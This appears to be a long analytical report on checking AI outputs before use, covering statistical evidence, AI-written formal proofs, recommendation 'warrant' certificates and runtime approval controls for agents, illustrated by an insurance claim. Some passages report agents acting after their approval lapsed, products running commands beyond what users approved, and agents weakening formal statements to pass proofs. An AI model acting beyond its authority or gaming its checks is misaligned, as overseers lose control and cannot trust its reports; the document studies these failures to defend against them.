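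Safety does not require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that must report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant value *y*, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0. When *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3. An explanation of the model would reveal that it uses *y*, yet *y* can never change its answer. Nor does a model have to withstand every possible attack, only those that are likely where people use it. That is still demanding for an insurer, since some claimants have a reason to forge documents.

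The account has two weaknesses. It depends on which situations count as similar, and Vandenburgh concedes that no simple measure captures this. Moving a patient a few centimetres is a small change in the world but may alter most of the pixels in an X-ray. The account also assumes that one must know something before acting on it, which seems too strict for low-stakes or reversible decisions. As Enoch and colleagues note, a deli's poor record is a good enough reason to avoid its sandwiches. Similarly, an insurer can pay a windscreen claim that is 99% likely to be valid without knowing that it is.

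### Is expected cost all that matters?

The main reply to all these arguments is that courts and companies should simply minimise the expected harm from their mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies this to criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. The probability that Joe is guilty is 0.99, so the court should convict him.

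Enoch and colleagues support part of this reply, even though they proposed sensitivity. They ask whether one would choose for one's children a legal system that convicts only on evidence meeting some philosophical standard, such as sensitivity, or one without this requirement that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Papineau (2019) goes further in *The disvalue of knowledge*, arguing that caring about knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics and does harm elsewhere too. This is a minority view of statistical evidence. In a survey of the debate, Ross writes that defending a bus company's liability on its market share alone is heretical among philosophers.

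Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism* responds by asking what happens if the police find the other 99 people with televisions. The evidence against each is the same as the evidence against Joe, so a court that convicts him must convict them all, and would then knowingly convict an innocent person. Smith concludes that if this is unacceptable, convicting Joe is too.

A defender of thresholds can answer that every legal system convicts some innocent people. If courts convicted 1,000 unrelated defendants who were each 99% likely to be guilty, the chance that at least one was innocent would be over 99.99%. Smith replies that accepting a risk of mistakes is different from deliberately convicting an innocent person. The difference is real, but it would matter little to anyone innocent among the 1,000. Smith's argument also covers only cases like the riot, where the same evidence counts against everyone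 in a group known to include someone innocent. It would stop the insurer from refusing all 100 hail claims, but not from refusing unrelated claims with a fraud score of 0.99.

Enoch and colleagues have a more practical objection to bare statistics, based on incentives. If nearly everyone at a stadium has climbed the fence, and courts convict spectators on that basis, a spectator will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no incentive to buy one. Similarly, if an insurer refused every claim from a street known for fraud, customers there would gain nothing by being honest. Enoch and colleagues admit that incentives are often more complicated than this, so the objection is stronger in some cases than in others.

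It also matters who bears the loss when an output is wrong. An insurer that pays 100 claims, each 99% likely to be valid, will lose money on about one of them, and can choose to accept that loss. If it refuses 100 claims because each is 99% likely to be false, the loss falls on about one honest claimant, who never agreed to the policy. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that good average performance should not be enough to justify treating exceptional people badly. Anyone applying a data-driven rule should first have to show that it strikes an appropriate balance between individual circumstances, possible harm and uncertainty.

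For most claims, though, the two sides would give the handler the same advice. In the choice between legal systems, better evidence is assumed to bring more mistakes, but opening a file usually both improves the evidence and prevents mistakes. On expected cost alone, she should open the file whenever doing so costs less than the losses it prevents. The philosophers' disagreement matters mainly when there is nothing more to find out, or when finding out costs more than it saves.

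### What a better score could include

Some of these failures are faults in particular scores, and an insurer could correct them. Others would remain even if the score were perfect.

| What can go wrong | Can a better score allow for it? | What the insurer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes with the prompt or the run | Yes | Several runs, and past cases to calibrate their agreement |
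| Every version makes the same mistake | Yes, in part | A source of evidence with different weaknesses |
| The score describes the wrong group of cases | Yes, if there are enough data | Past results for the relevant features |
| The evidence has changed since the model read it | No | A check of the file before acting |
| The person acting is not entitled to act | No | A check of the rules on who may act |

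Yorke's results show how a score could take instability into account. The default configuration matched the human label 79% of the time on the unanimous questions and about 40% of the time on the others. An organisation could use those percentages as confidence scores for similar questions, though it would have to run the model eight times for each one.

Such a score still couldn't pick out the 191 questions on which all eight configurations differed from the human coders. To find them, the organisation needs evidence from outside the model, such as a human label or a check against the original document. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

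A score can also be based on the wrong group. In 1991 officials at a New York airport arrested Charles Shonubi, who was carrying 427.4 grams of heroin from Nigeria. At his sentencing, the prosecution relied on his seven earlier trips and on data from 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport. Its expert calculated a 99% probability that Shonubi had already smuggled at least 2,090.2 grams. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and statistics about toll collectors would presumably have given a very different estimate.

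According to *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), choosing a reference class amounts to choosing which variables a statistical model includes. An insurer can therefore improve a score by adding a relevant variable, such as whether the repair estimates conflict. On similar grounds, Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just probabilities*, defends the view that legal standards of proof are probability thresholds. He argues that finding the right probability takes causal analysis as well as statistics. On this view, the court was right to reject Betty Smith's claim if a causal analysis of her evidence would have given a lower probability than Rapid Transit's share of the buses.

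### What no score can include

Even an ideal score reflects only the information that went into it. Suppose the model gives the $4,800 payout a score of 0.98 on Monday, and the garage sends a revised estimate on Tuesday. The score is still right for Monday's file, but it is no longer a reason to pay. If 3% of estimates change before payment, the insurer could lower every score slightly to allow for this. But this claim would get the same deduction as claims whose estimates hadn't changed. The handler can find out whether the estimate has changed only by checking the file for a new one.

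A score also cannot give anyone the authority to make a payout, however likely the payout is to be correct. Even a high probability that a handler has authority does not give it to her, because the company sets her limit. A search of the company's rules might make it 99% likely that her limit is $5,000, but if it is actually lower than $4,800, the $4,800 payment is unauthorised even if the full amount is owed.

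## How can a single output be tested before it is used?

People can check some AI outputs without trusting the model that produced them. The clearest case is a proof written for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq in which every statement and step has an exact form. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow from the definitions and earlier steps. The kernel applies the same check whether a careful mathematician wrote the proof or a model found it by repeated guessing.

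Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than anyone will read. To rely on the result, a mathematician only has to trust Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, and confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

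Computer code usually gets a weaker check. A programmer runs it on inputs for which she knows the correct results. A failed test shows that there is a bug, and anyone can repeat the test to confirm it. But code that passes every test may still fail on an input she did not try. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes this as the difference between claims about some inputs and claims about all of them.

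A reader can also compare a claim with the source it cites. If a model takes its $4,800 figure from a repair estimate, the claims handler can open the estimate. This takes more judgement than running a test, because she has to decide whether the estimate supports the figure. The *Lopez* citation showed that confirming the source exists is not enough.

### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

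Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. It used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the start-up Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem expressed the expected results of 239 such tests as formal properties. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program had to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel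 checked them. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and according to *Pre-QED* (2026), people need to review essentially none of them.

These proofs show more than the fuzz tests could, because they cover every input up to the size limit. But what they prove about a library depends on its harness. Some harnesses check that a file is unchanged after the library compresses and decompresses it, and the proof then covers that too. If a harness only passes data in, the proof shows that the library won't crash, but not that its results are right. For example, a payout calculator that returned $0 for every claim would pass with such a harness. *Pre-QED* argues that harnesses written for fuzzing may not suit verification.

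The proofs also assume a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. An insurer that runs the same library on Intel processors is running different compiled code. Claude also patched bugs it found, so for some libraries the proof applies to the patched version, which may not be the one the insurer has installed.

The description of the environment can be wrong. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents wrote roughly 1.6 million lines of proof about xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which the proofs had to assume was correct. The finished proofs show that the kernel does not crash, but they don't show that it prevents one process from reading another's data.

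Keles therefore wants people to name the properties that have been verified instead of calling software "formally verified". What people have to trust can still be short compared with the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against an approved specification, the formal statement of what the code should do. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, so people who want to rely on the result have to examine about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

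### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot test whether the statement it has checked is the one people wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) divide this problem into whether the formal model matches the real program and whether the specification matches what people intended. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but other researchers have documented the same failures.

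*FaithformBench* (2026) tests systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. In one example, the researchers gave a system a deliberate mistake, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system translated the sentence but added the assumption that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. The false claim therefore became provable, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

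Some bad translations are easier to catch than others. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that its value at some point is at least as high as at every other point. One faulty version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes it false, so nobody can prove it and the error will come to light. Another faulty version says only that for each point, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first. A model could prove this version in one line and present it as the real theorem.

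Such mistakes are common even in material that experts have approved. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which its makers had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. They add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

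The insurer can make the same mistake with a much simpler check. Suppose its software confirms that each proposed payout equals the total on a repair estimate in the file. The $4,800 payout, taken from the estimate for the wrong car, would pass. It would fail if the software also required the registration number on the estimate to match the one on the policy. Both checks are fully reliable at what they do, but the first doesn't test whether the estimate is for the right car. Someone who knows how claims go wrong should therefore choose which property to check, before the model produces its answer.

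### Recommendations with no known right answer

Many outputs are recommendations that no proof, test or source can settle. An insurer may ask a model which of two garages to use, or whether to repair or replace a type of part. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes checking such a recommendation by changing the question and seeing when the answer changes.

They define warrant by how widely a recommendation is supported. The starting point is a choice between two options in a stated context. A refinement is a narrower context within that one, and an extension is a broader or related context outside it. If the question is about managers, HR managers are a refinement. Employees in general are an extension, and so are HR employees, a group that overlaps with managers. A recommendation then has one of four levels of warrant:

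- No Warrant, if it is not supported in the stated context.
- Conditional Warrant, if it is supported there but not in some reasonable refinement.
- Basic Warrant, if it is supported there and in every reasonable refinement, but not in some reasonable extension.
- Strong Warrant, if it is supported in all of these.

For Vardi and Sedoc, warrant belongs to the recommendation and nobody can observe it directly, whereas for Karnatak and colleagues it depends on what a particular user can see and check. Vardi and Sedoc estimate warrant with a "reliance certificate", a record of how a model answers four tiers of test questions (T0 to T3).

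Vardi and Sedoc mention the question "Is a laptop or a tablet preferable for college students?" Suppose a model answers "laptop". The test questions below follow their procedure, but the results are invented.

| Tier | What changes | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | The same question, ten more times | Laptop every time |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | "A tablet or a laptop"; "which is worse"; both changes together; "university students" | The laptop is preferred in all four |
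| T2 | The context becomes narrower | Engineering students, law students, art students and five other groups | Laptop for seven groups, tablet for art students |
| T3 | The context becomes broader or shifts | Students in general, high-school students and six other groups | Laptop for six groups, tablet for two |

In T1, a model that prefers the laptop should answer "tablet" when the question is which is worse, so that reply counts as agreement. The certificate records the number of test questions and the number of reversals in each tier, here (10, 0), (4, 0), (8, 1) and (8, 2). A tier counts as passed only if it has no reversals at all. The category then depends on the earliest failure:

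| Test results | Category assigned | What the user still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A reversal in T0 or T1 | No Warrant | Whether there is any basis for the recommendation |
| T0 and T1 passed, a reversal in T2 | Conditional Warrant | Which narrower case applies |
| T0 to T2 passed, a reversal in T3 | Basic Warrant | Whether the decision reaches beyond the stated context |
| No reversals | Strong Warrant | Nothing further about the context, as far as the tests go |

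The laptop recommendation gets Conditional Warrant because the model did not choose the laptop for art students. A college should therefore ask who will use the devices before it orders laptops for everyone. If the model had chosen the laptop for all eight narrower groups, the recommendation would have had Basic Warrant. If it had answered "tablet" once in the ten repeats, the recommendation would have had No Warrant. Passing a later tier cannot make up for failing an earlier one, since there is little point in knowing that a recommendation extends to high-school students if it has no support for college students.

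This is more useful to the college than a score of 0.80, which would not have told it what to look into.

### How well the certificate did

Vardi and Sedoc tried the procedure on 100 questions and seven models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reworded, narrower and broader versions. As a check, 18 people compared 24 of these versions with the originals, and the majority classified 23 as intended.

The researchers had chosen questions without readily verifiable answers, so they could not check the certificates against correct answers. They used several indirect comparisons instead. For the first, they assembled another 40 questions in ten sets of four, one for each level of warrant. Subject experts wrote five of the sets, and other experts reviewed the five that Vardi and Sedoc wrote. For all six models in this test, the average category never fell from one of the experts' levels to the next. The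 trend was statistically significant for five of the models.

They also asked people the original 100 questions, with 20 to 22 answers to each, and measured consensus as

|*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers choosing each option. An even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1. If a recommendation holds in most versions of a situation, people who picture different versions should still agree on it, so Vardi and Sedoc expected more consensus where warrant was higher. Finally, they asked each model how confident it was from 0 to 100. The correlations below compare rankings, so 1 would mean that two measures rank the questions identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated.

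| Model | No Warrant (of 100) | Strong Warrant (of 100) | Correlation with human consensus | Correlation with stated confidence | Same category as experts (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 26 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 31 | 0.497 | 0.591 | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78 | 9 | 0.369 | 0.227 | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47 | 27 | 0.520 | 0.465 | 52.5% |
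| GPT-5.6-sol | 25 | 36 | 0.411 | 0.571 | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 15 | 0.145 | 0.219 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 32 | 0.585 | 0.541 | Not tested |

Random guessing would match the experts' category 25% of the time, so GPT-4.1-nano did little better than chance. GPT-5.6-sol did much better. It gave Strong Warrant to all ten questions that the experts had placed in that category, but missed the experts' exact category on four in ten questions overall.

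The correlation with consensus was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Differences in question difficulty did not fully explain it, because it hardly weakened when Vardi and Sedoc allowed for how long people took to answer. Most of the information came from the early tiers. Adding T1 to T0 significantly improved the prediction of consensus for six of the seven models, and adding T2 did so for four. Adding T3 did so for none, but so few recommendations had Basic Warrant that any difference was hard to detect. The distinction between Basic and Strong Warrant therefore has the least support.

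Stated confidence and warrant are related but do not always match. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell out a 100-seat venue or fill 750 of the 1,000 seats in a larger one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both reported 100% confidence in their choice, then failed T0 and T1. GPT-5.6-sol reported 95% and failed T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence when it chose between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to study, but its choice passed every tier.

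The ticket question may have no good answer, since some artists want a full house and others want a larger audience. Vardi and Sedoc accept that a model may reasonably vary when two options are close. The error was that the output expressed certainty about a choice that changed when someone asked again. An insurer relying only on the stated scores would have treated those two recommendations as the safest of all.

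### Stable but wrong

A reversal in T0 or T1 is good evidence against relying on a recommendation. If swapping the order of two garages changes which one a model recommends, the answer depends partly on the order, which has nothing to do with the garages' quality. Stability is much weaker evidence in favour of reliance. If a model has wrong information about one garage, it can recommend the other in all thirty tests. Likewise, the eight configurations agreed on 191 labels that the human coders rejected.

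Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that repeated testing cannot remove a systematic error, and that a "stubborn" model might earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. They suggest trying each candidate model on a wide range of questions before using it, to find models whose certificates are almost all high or almost all low. They also point out that within each family, the more capable models came closer to the experts' ordering.

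Their best evidence comes from the 30 expert-graded questions, out of 40, for which the experts had named the better option. Whenever a model's recommendation on one of these was stable enough to earn more than No Warrant, it matched the experts' choice. But 30 questions are few, and the experts had chosen or reviewed them as clear examples. The result is less reassuring about a subject on which a model has learned something false. Testing the model on a wide range of questions would not reveal the problem either, since it could behave normally on everything else. And for four of the six models, at least one question was rated above No Warrant even though the experts saw no basis for either option.

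The comparison with human consensus does not help here, because it ignores which option people chose. If all 22 people chose the train over the motorcycle as the safer way to travel, consensus would be 1 whichever one the model recommended. Consensus is also a poor measure of truth. Asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, people split 14 to 8, although research can answer that question. Vardi and Sedoc expected the relationship to be imperfect and treat consensus as separate from warrant. The models' results support that caution. GPT-5.6-sol matched the experts far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but its certificates correlated less well with consensus.

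The philosophy behind the certificate suggests also testing whether the model changes its answer when the facts require it. Vardi and Sedoc draw on the idea of safety, which requires a belief to remain true in similar situations. Their tests show only that the recommendation stays the same, which is good only where the right answer stays the same too. They also cite Robert Nozick's condition that a person would give up a belief if it were false. A certificate without reversals cannot show that a model meets this condition.

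An insurer could therefore add a control question, much as a hospital runs a control sample through a blood analyser. If a model recommends repairing chipped windscreens instead of replacing them, the insurer could add a case in which its experienced handlers always replace the glass, such as a long crack in front of the driver. If the model still recommends repair, its stability across the other cases is little reason to trust it. The control question would also detect a model that gives the same answer whatever the facts, and would do so on the subject where the insurer plans to use it.

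### Which variations to test

A certificate covers only the refinements that were tested. If a recommendation fails in 1 of every 20 reasonable refinements, a test of eight chosen at random will miss the failure about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Vardi and Sedoc note that testing too few refinements can only make warrant look stronger than it is. They recommend using knowledge of the field to choose the refinements and letting decision-makers add their own. For example, a claims handler might know that repairs to one make of car often go wrong and add a test that a general-purpose model may omit.

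Chance can also lower the category. If a model picks the laptop 95% of the time, the chance that all ten repeats agree is only about 60%, so the recommendation would get No Warrant about four times in ten. Vardi and Sedoc's solution is to repeat individual test questions and look at the number of reversals as well as the category, since the certificate records both. For a low-stakes decision, one reversal in ten may be acceptable.

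A harder problem is that the definitions depend on "reasonable" refinements and extensions, and Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined. They reply that philosophers do the same. Timothy Williamson, for example, uses the idea of a close possibility without defining closeness, and his theory is still informative. However, they don't allow anyone to decide whether a variation is reasonable by checking whether the recommendation still holds under it.

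The restriction is sensible, but it gives whoever writes the test questions a lot of control. Almost any recommendation fails in some broader context, so a long list of extensions would leave hardly any recommendations with Strong Warrant, while a short list of near-synonyms would give it to most. A company selling the model would have a reason to prefer the short list. In the study, "reasonable" meant in practice whatever Claude Haiku 4.5 produced, because the researchers used all the narrower and broader questions it wrote without screening them. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the variations under revised instructions, the correlation with consensus fell from 0.557 to 0.384 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.411 to 0.283 for GPT-5.6-sol, but it remained significant for all six models tested. The general pattern does not depend on one set of questions, but the category of a particular recommendation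 might. An organisation should at least fix its list before it sees the recommendation, and keep the list with the certificate so that others can judge it.

### When to use which test

The certificate currently covers only choices between two options. Vardi and Sedoc expect that rankings and numerical predictions would need a different definition of a reversal. The insurer could turn its $4,800 claim into a choice between paying and refusing, but a model that has read the estimate for the wrong car may well recommend payment every time, however the question is worded. The procedure would then use about 30 extra queries and still miss an error that a handler could find by opening one document. When a source, a calculation or a test can settle the matter, it is a better check than the certificate.

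The certificate is more useful when nothing of this kind is available. Even then, Vardi and Sedoc do not treat it as a rule for action. A certificate that is sufficient for a decision that is easy to reverse may not be sufficient for one that is hard to reverse. It also does not establish whether the person acting is entitled to act.

They did not test whether people make better decisions when they have a certificate. This is hard to study because the certificate is meant for cases where nobody knows the right answer, so there is often nothing to score the decisions against. They suggest studying decisions whose quality becomes clear later. The windscreen example would suit this, because a customer whose repair fails comes back for new glass.

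## How can an approval pipeline apply the criterion?

An approval pipeline can turn each of the four questions in the working definition into a check that runs before an action takes effect. Bhadane and colleagues specify such a pipeline for claims, underwriting, lending and benefits, and the $4,800 payout is their example. In their version, the agent approves the payout itself, because the amount is within its $5,000 limit. A separate program, the controller, then decides whether the payment may go ahead.

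### The $4,800 payout, step by step

1. Register the actions that matter. An engineer lists every action that changes an official record or commits the insurer to something, and marks how hard each one is to undo. Paying a claim goes on the list as irreversible. The agent cannot edit the list and has no credentials for the payment system. Only another program, the connector, can pay, and it needs the controller's permission each time.
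2. Record facts separately from the model's summary. A permanent log stores the garage's estimate of $4,800 as a fact, along with its source. It stores the agent's sentence "hail damage, recommend payment" as an assertion. In the underwriting example, an agent reduces three separate problems with a property to "one material issue". Because the log still contains all three, the controller can detect the contradiction.
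3. Check the required evidence and its source. The insurer's rules might require proof that the policy was in force and an estimate with the same registration number as the policy. The controller checks that each item is there, where it came from and whether it agrees with the other facts.
4. Check authority. The agent may have technical access to approve a payout of any size, but the controller applies the $5,000 limit. The payout passes.
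5. Choose an outcome. The controller can allow the payment, ask for missing evidence, escalate to someone with more authority, pause until a problem clears up, or deny the payment. Every rule that applies votes for an outcome, and the strictest vote wins. Here every rule votes to allow.
6. Tie the permission to the facts behind it. The controller stores everything it used, including the amount, the estimate, the agent's limit and the version of the rules.
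7. Recheck just before payment. The connector asks whether the permission is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the payment instruction.

### The revised estimate arrives

Suppose the agent approves the payout on Monday and the payment is due on Wednesday. On Tuesday the garage finds more damage and sends a revised estimate of $7,200.

Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the controller's current permission to proceed. Monday's approval stays in the log as an accurate record of what the agent decided, but the allowance lapses because it depended on the amount, which has changed. The controller runs its checks again, finds that $7,200 is above the agent's limit, and escalates the claim to a senior handler while the connector holds the payment. Her approval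 does not release the money until the controller has checked all the current requirements again and issued a new allowance for $7,200.

If the garage withdrew its revision and returned to $4,800, the old allowance would still not apply and the controller would have to decide again, because the log would still contain the change to the figure. A change unrelated to the payment, such as the claimant's new telephone number, does not affect an allowance.

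A much simpler system could have stopped this payment by comparing the amount with the agent's limit on Wednesday. The stored facts matter more when a change affects neither the amount nor the approver's authority. Suppose the senior handler approves the $7,200, and an inspector then reports that half of the dents are older than the storm. A check of the amount and her authority would still let the payment through, even though she approved it without knowing about the old dents. Under Bhadane and colleagues' design, the inspector's report cancels the allowance if the rules list the cause of the damage among the facts that matter.

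The design also depends on the report reaching the log. If the report is still in somebody's inbox on Wednesday, every check will pass and the connector will make the payment.

### Eight ways for the process to fail

Bhadane and colleagues list eight failures that a pipeline like this should address. The examples below apply them to the hail claim.

| Failure | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
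| Unauthorised commitment | The agent approves $7,200. | Escalate |
| Stale decision | The insurer relies on Monday's approval after Tuesday's estimate. | Pause and decide again |
| Incomplete evidence | Nobody has confirmed that the policy was in force. | Ask for evidence |
| Unsupported assessment | The agent reports that the estimates agree, but the log contains two that conflict. | Allow under observation or escalate, depending on whether the action can be undone |
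| Prohibited commitment | The payee is on a sanctions list. | Deny |
| Unclear rules | The claim falls between an old set of rules and a new one, and neither covers it. | Pause |
| A summary replaces the facts | The file keeps the agent's summary but not the estimates. | Store facts and summaries separately from the start |
| Bypass | An employee pays through a banking website that the controller does not cover. | None, because the controller never sees the payment |

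The list is meant to be complete for a single workflow step, but it leaves out technical faults and unwritten rules. It also leaves out the garage's honest mistake in measuring the damage, because the insurer's process worked as intended.

### The 42-case replay

To test the design, Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 case histories through the controller. They used no live agent, and they wrote the histories, the rules and the expected outcomes themselves. Of the 42 cases, 27 contained a failure and 15 were clean. The comparison system checked each proposal only once, by design.

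In 15 cases an approval became invalid after the agent had obtained it. The controller detected all 15, while the comparison system detected none. The controller held 14 of the actions before they started and compensated for the other, where the facts changed while the action was under way. Both systems caught the eight failures that were already present when the agent made its proposal. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect under the comparison system and one under the controller.

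The replay shows that the software follows its specification. It is weak evidence that an insurer needs this design, because a system that applied its rules again before payment could have caught many of the same changes. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test against such a system. The replay also cannot show how often approvals go stale in real work. Two of the four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in runtime control.

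### Checking at the instant of commitment

Security advisories offer better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, a user approved a command on the screen and the product ran it with hidden arguments. In the other five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. The vendors have fixed all 17. Because 13 of the advisories concern one product, the sample is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

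In Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, the service that carries out the action makes the final check at the instant the change becomes permanent. The check requires one complete justification, in which the approval is still in force, the facts behind it still hold, any earlier steps are finished, nobody has cancelled this route to the action, and the request exactly matches what the approver allowed.

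All of these parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose a handler approves a $4,800 payment based on one estimate, and the garage then replaces it with another for the same total but different repairs. A senior handler approves payment on the new estimate, then withdraws her approval. Software that checks separately for an approval in force and a current estimate will find both and pay, even though the only remaining approval is for the old estimate. CommitGate rejects this combination of an old approval and a new estimate.

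An insurer might try to avoid all this by telling the agent to stop when its approval lapses. Santos-Grueiro tested that with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table shows in how many runs the model completed the task without authority.

| Model | No notice | Timely notice | Model could look up the status |
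|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. Without a notice, models could not have discovered some of the changes, so those figures don't fairly measure carelessness. The status column is better evidence, and it shows that most of the models often did not look. A notice worked well for the three stronger models, but an approval can also lapse after a model's last chance to read one, so the payment service has to make the final check itself.

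When the service did so, no unauthorised change went through. That was bound to happen, because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. A more informative result is that the service blocked no legitimate changes in runs where nothing had been altered. In a separate test with LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, the check needlessly blocked three or four writes per model. It tied each approval to the whole record, so a write could be blocked by a change to a field that no one had read.

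### Evidence rules and signed statements

A pipeline also needs rules about what counts as evidence. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system whose rules name the type of evidence each action requires. For example, if an action requires a signed estimate for a car, ten informal notes cannot replace it. A rule that denies an action always overrides one that sends it to review, and both override one that allows it. If no rule covers an action, a person reviews it.

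On 60,000 artificial cases, VeriWeave made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Without the evidence check, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of the cases. These figures show that the evidence check matters within the system, but the answer key was based on the same ideas about evidence and review as VeriWeave's rules.

A second test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched only 80% of their labels. In all 30 of its errors, it sent an action to review that both people would have allowed. They would have allowed 80 actions, so VeriWeave held up more than a third of the legitimate ones. The language model Gemma 4 31B matched 97.3% of the labels and, like VeriWeave, never allowed an action that the two people would have stopped.

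This doesn't settle whether a model could replace the rules. Only 70 of the scenarios called for review or denial, and even with no errors in those 70, the true rate of wrong permissions could be as high as about 4%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue for fixed rules mainly because anyone can rerun a decision with the same inputs and get the same result. That would be useful to a claimant or an auditor who challenges a refusal.

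Neither approach helps if the agent can supply false evidence. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) borrows a solution from institutions that require separate bodies to confirm separate facts. For example, before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, one source confirms the patient's record, another checks for dangerous interactions and a third confirms the doctor's licence. In the paper's design, the agent declares what it wants to do and receives a unique identifier for that action. It then collects a statement from each source containing the identifier and an expiry time. Each source digitally signs its statement so that the agent cannot forge it.

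For the payout, the garage could sign the estimate and the policy department could sign a statement that cover was in force. If the agent submitted an estimate the garage had signed for a different claim, the identifier would not match and the system would refuse to pay. However, a signed statement stays valid until it expires. If the estimate is valid for an hour and the garage revises it after ten minutes, the insurer could still pay the old amount for the remaining fifty minutes. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends short expiry times or a last check for facts that can change suddenly. He has built a working example but reports no performance measurements, and he writes from a company address, metaphora.ai.

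### Recording the decision and checking the result

An auditor who wants to know why the insurer paid needs a complete record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes an agent that issues a $450 refund just before a database crash. The crash erases the last few seconds of the log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so an auditor could detect a change to an old entry. But when the newest entries disappear, the remaining fingerprints still match, so the log looks complete.

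Shaw's system therefore stores each decision before it answers the agent, and gives no permission if it cannot store the decision. He tested it with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and a full disk. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision the system returned was in the log. He also tested a weaker version that answered before the database had finished saving. It lost seven decisions in five crashes, and all five logs still passed the integrity check.

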